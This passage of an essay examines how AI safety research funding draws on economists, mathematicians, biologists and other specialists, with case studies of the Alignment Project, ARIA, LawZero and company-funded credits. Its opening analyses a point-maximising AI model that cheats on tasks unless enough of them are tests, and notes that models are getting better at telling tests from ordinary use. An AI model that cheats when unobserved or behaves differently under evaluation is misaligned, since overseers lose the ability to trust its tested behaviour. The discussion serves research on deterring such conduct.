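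(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 5 = 1 − 6*p*.

This is negative if *p* is more than one sixth, so a model that only maximizes points will stop cheating once more than one task in six is a test. That is a lot of testing. If the penalty were 999 points instead of 5, it would be enough for more than one task in 1,000 to be a test.

The economist can work out how many tests are needed, but needs an engineer to check whether the assumptions hold. Models are getting better at telling tests from ordinary use, and erasing a model's memory won't prevent this if the tests look artificial. A real model also may not weigh gains and losses as the economist assumes. The grant is useful for safety only if economists and engineers work on such questions together.

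It is too early to judge the result. Nine months after the award, neither Bergemann and Morris nor the recipients of the other 59 grants appear to have published anything from their projects. Nine months is not long for a theoretical paper in economics, but AI changes quickly, and developers may have changed how their models store memories by the time the paper comes out.

### A programme that changed its plan

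A directed programme suits a funder that knows what it wants to build and needs the parts to fit together. A programme director divides one goal into pieces and finds a team for each, rather than choosing the best proposals on many subjects.

ARIA set up Safeguarded AI to pursue guaranteed safe AI, which relies on proofs about a mathematical model of the world. The original plan had three parts: a computer language and platform for writing such models and checking proofs, machine learning to help domain experts build the models, and real-world demonstrations. In a separate call, ARIA sought economists, lawyers, and social and political scientists to work on how society could govern these systems (ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*).

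In June 2025, ARIA invited bids for a single £18 million award to lead the machine-learning part, according to a listing of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). It cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published that November, the programme's director said AI models had improved so quickly that he expected many of the capabilities he had meant to fund to "come online soon by default". He had already thought it more likely than not that no team would win. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer suggested stopping the competition immediately.

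Stopping was probably right, since £18 million is a lot to spend on something that AI companies will soon sell anyway. A funder that had already awarded the money would have found it much harder to stop. But the applicants had spent weeks or months on their bids, and a professor who had turned down other work to prepare one would hesitate to apply again.

Nora Ammann, previously the programme's technical specialist, has since taken over as director. In May 2026, ARIA revised the plan to concentrate on the mathematical tools and on cybersecurity. The plan still mentions power grids, supply chains and clinical trials as areas where the tools might be shown to work, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* update names cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely starting points. If those remain the priorities, the programme will need chip designers and security engineers sooner than doctors or hydrologists.

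### Founding grants

A founding grant pays for a new organisation where researchers can work together on problems that do not clearly fit existing institutions. A mathematics department, for example, rarely hires people to study neural networks, and an AI company may not want a theorist who spends three years on one definition.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded MAISI, the mathematicians' institute, with an initial $10 million. That is modest compared with what governments have begun to pay for AI safety. Most of the money will probably go to people from outside AI, because the institute's main purpose is to bring in mathematicians. Hemmadi notes that the funder has had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

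LawZero is a Montreal non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in June 2025. It aims to build "Scientist AI", a system that reasons about what is true without pursuing goals of its own, and that could block dangerous actions by other AI systems. It started with 15 staff and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million for more researchers, computers in Canada and an office in Berlin. Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's Polish-language report *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*.

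When Canada joined the Alignment Project, Government of Canada (2025) listed the maximum grant of £1 million as C$1.8 million. At that rate, LawZero could receive about £167 million, six times the total of all 60 Alignment Project grants. But BetaKit describes LawZero's team as AI researchers, and much of the money will go to computing, so the size of the grant is poor evidence that governments are paying for other disciplines.

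With a founding grant, funders also risk a lot of money on one idea. The Alignment Project would have 12 successes if a fifth of its grants produced something useful, but if Scientist AI doesn't work, Canada and Germany will have some computers and a group of experienced researchers without the safe system they paid for. Because they committed "up to" a set amount, the two governments could reduce this risk by releasing the money in stages and asking outside specialists to check the progress before each one.

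Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will employ more people from outside computer science. HM Treasury gave it £100 million of a £165 million package, with the rest going to disease surveillance and medical countermeasures. But the lab will mainly use AI to detect biological threats of any origin, so much of its work will be biosecurity rather than AI safety research.

### Contracts for tests

A contract suits a narrow question that the buyer can write down in advance. Suppose AISI wants three chemists to each check the same 200 test questions, at 20 minutes a question and £80 an hour. The work would take 200 hours in total and cost £16,000. The chemists could finish within a few weeks. Running a grant competition for a job this small would make little sense, since the smallest Alignment Project grant was £50,000.

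Governments can also use contracts to buy things that don't exist yet. The October package includes another £60 million for a British scheme that pays companies to develop solutions to public problems, including AI security and assurance. As with Anthropic's outside testers, the weakness is that a contractor answers the buyer's question even if a specialist would have asked a better one. The buyer could set aside a tenth of the fee for the chemists to investigate whatever worries them most. In this example, that would pay for 20 hours, enough to explore a surprising answer.

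### When AI companies pay

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also back the project. These companies sell the systems that the researchers study. AISI, which runs the fund, also tests the companies' models.

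The main safeguard is that the companies don't choose the projects. OpenAI said its money would not influence the selection and would only increase the number of teams the fund could support (Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*). Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research, said the field needed "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches", according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*.

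The timing supports OpenAI's promise. AISI published its research areas in August 2025 and announced OpenAI's support the following February, on the same day it announced the winners, so the company probably had little chance to shape the first call. Pooling the money also helps, because no researcher depends on one company for a whole grant. The funders are also public, whereas FrontierMath's contributors had to wonder who paid for that project.

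But a promise about one round doesn't remove the pressure on the next. Without OpenAI's contribution, the fund could have paid for about 12 fewer projects of average size. AISI's staff know this when they decide what research to ask for, and they could avoid an awkward subject without anyone at OpenAI asking them to. A company could prevent this by committing its money for several rounds at once, with no right to withdraw it over the choice of subjects or the results.

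Some of the fund's advisers have ties to applicants or AI companies. Kolter sits on both the Alignment Project's advisory board and OpenAI's board. Bengio is also an adviser, and LawZero, which he founded, won one of the first 60 grants. AISI says that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, but it didn't explain the advisers' role when it announced the winners. There is no evidence that either man influenced a decision in his own interest, and in such a small field the people best able to advise will often have connections to an applicant or a company. AISI could settle the question by publishing who took part in each decision and who stepped aside.

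Payment in kind can make researchers dependent on the companies providing it. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice the public money being used to set it up. The credits cost the companies less than their face value, because running a model costs less than the company charges for it. The lab's biologists may build their methods around these models and find it hard to switch. They would also need to know that the credits will continue if they publish something embarrassing about either company.

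### Short grants and slow laboratories

Almost seven months passed between the launch of the Alignment Project and its first awards. For a theorist this is a nuisance, but for a laboratory study it can decide whether the result is still relevant. The Active Site team worked for more than a year on its trial and published about six months after the last session. A similar team that answered an open call would need

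7 + 12 + 6 = 25 months

from the launch of the call to the paper, even if nothing went wrong. A model that was new when the call opened would by then be two years old. If the grant lasted only 12 months, it would also run out before anyone had analysed the results.

Funders can't speed up cell growth, but they can pay for a trial's slow preparation in advance. A standing team could keep a laboratory, ethical approval and a list of willing participants ready, then start a trial as soon as an important model appeared. Righetti's proposal for trials twice a year would need a team like this. Benchmarks and theorems don't require the same preparation, so short grants suit them better.

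Researchers also need to know when they can next apply for funding. In February 2026, the government expected a second round of the Alignment Project that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* stated that applications had closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. A university biologist who had spent the spring finding partners in computer science would have had no second round to apply to, and she couldn't keep a postdoctoral researcher waiting for a year without pay.

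### Finding out whether anyone used the expertise

Few funders report their awards by discipline, so nobody knows what share of AI safety money goes to people from outside computer science. AISI has published a list of its winners, but its announcement does not break down the £27 million by field. Counting projects would not show how the money is split, because grants vary in size. If a fund gives five biologists £100,000 each and five computer scientists £800,000 each, the biologists have half of the projects but only 11% of the money.

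Deciding who counts as an outsider is also difficult. Another of the 60 grants went to Eva Silverstein, a theoretical physicist at Stanford, and her colleague Surya Ganguli. They work on an *optimiser*, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's parameters during training. Engineers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions an ordinary optimiser will reach. Their method should reach different solutions with known probabilities, which might let engineers steer training towards safer ones. The grant counts as physics if funders classify it by Silverstein's field, and as machine learning if they classify it by subject. Funders should record both, along with how much of each grant pays for the time of people trained in each field.

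Even good spending records would not show whether anyone used the specialists' knowledge. A virologist may lend her name to a proposal, attend two meetings and never see the final test. To check for this, a funder could ask applicants to name in advance a decision that the specialist will make, such as which mistakes a beginner is likely to make. The team would then keep a short log of what it changed on her advice. An empty log would mean that the engineers either needed no help or ignored it, and the funder could usually find out which by calling the virologist.

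The funder could also measure what the virologist added. Suppose engineers check a draft of 100 questions and find ten faults, while the virologist, working separately, finds 25, including eight of the same ones. If a third person confirms them all, she has found 17 faults that the engineers missed. A funder is best placed to repeat this on a larger scale because it decides who gets the money. It could take 40 teams of engineers, randomly choose 20 to receive extra money for a specialist, and have outsiders count the faults in all 40 tests without knowing which teams had a specialist.

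Theory needs a different measure, because a theorem can be correct and have no practical effect. In two or three years, the funder of Bergemann and Morris's grant could check whether their results had led any developer or testing institute to change what a model remembers or how often they test it. If only other economists cite the work, the grant may have paid for good economics without making any AI system safer.
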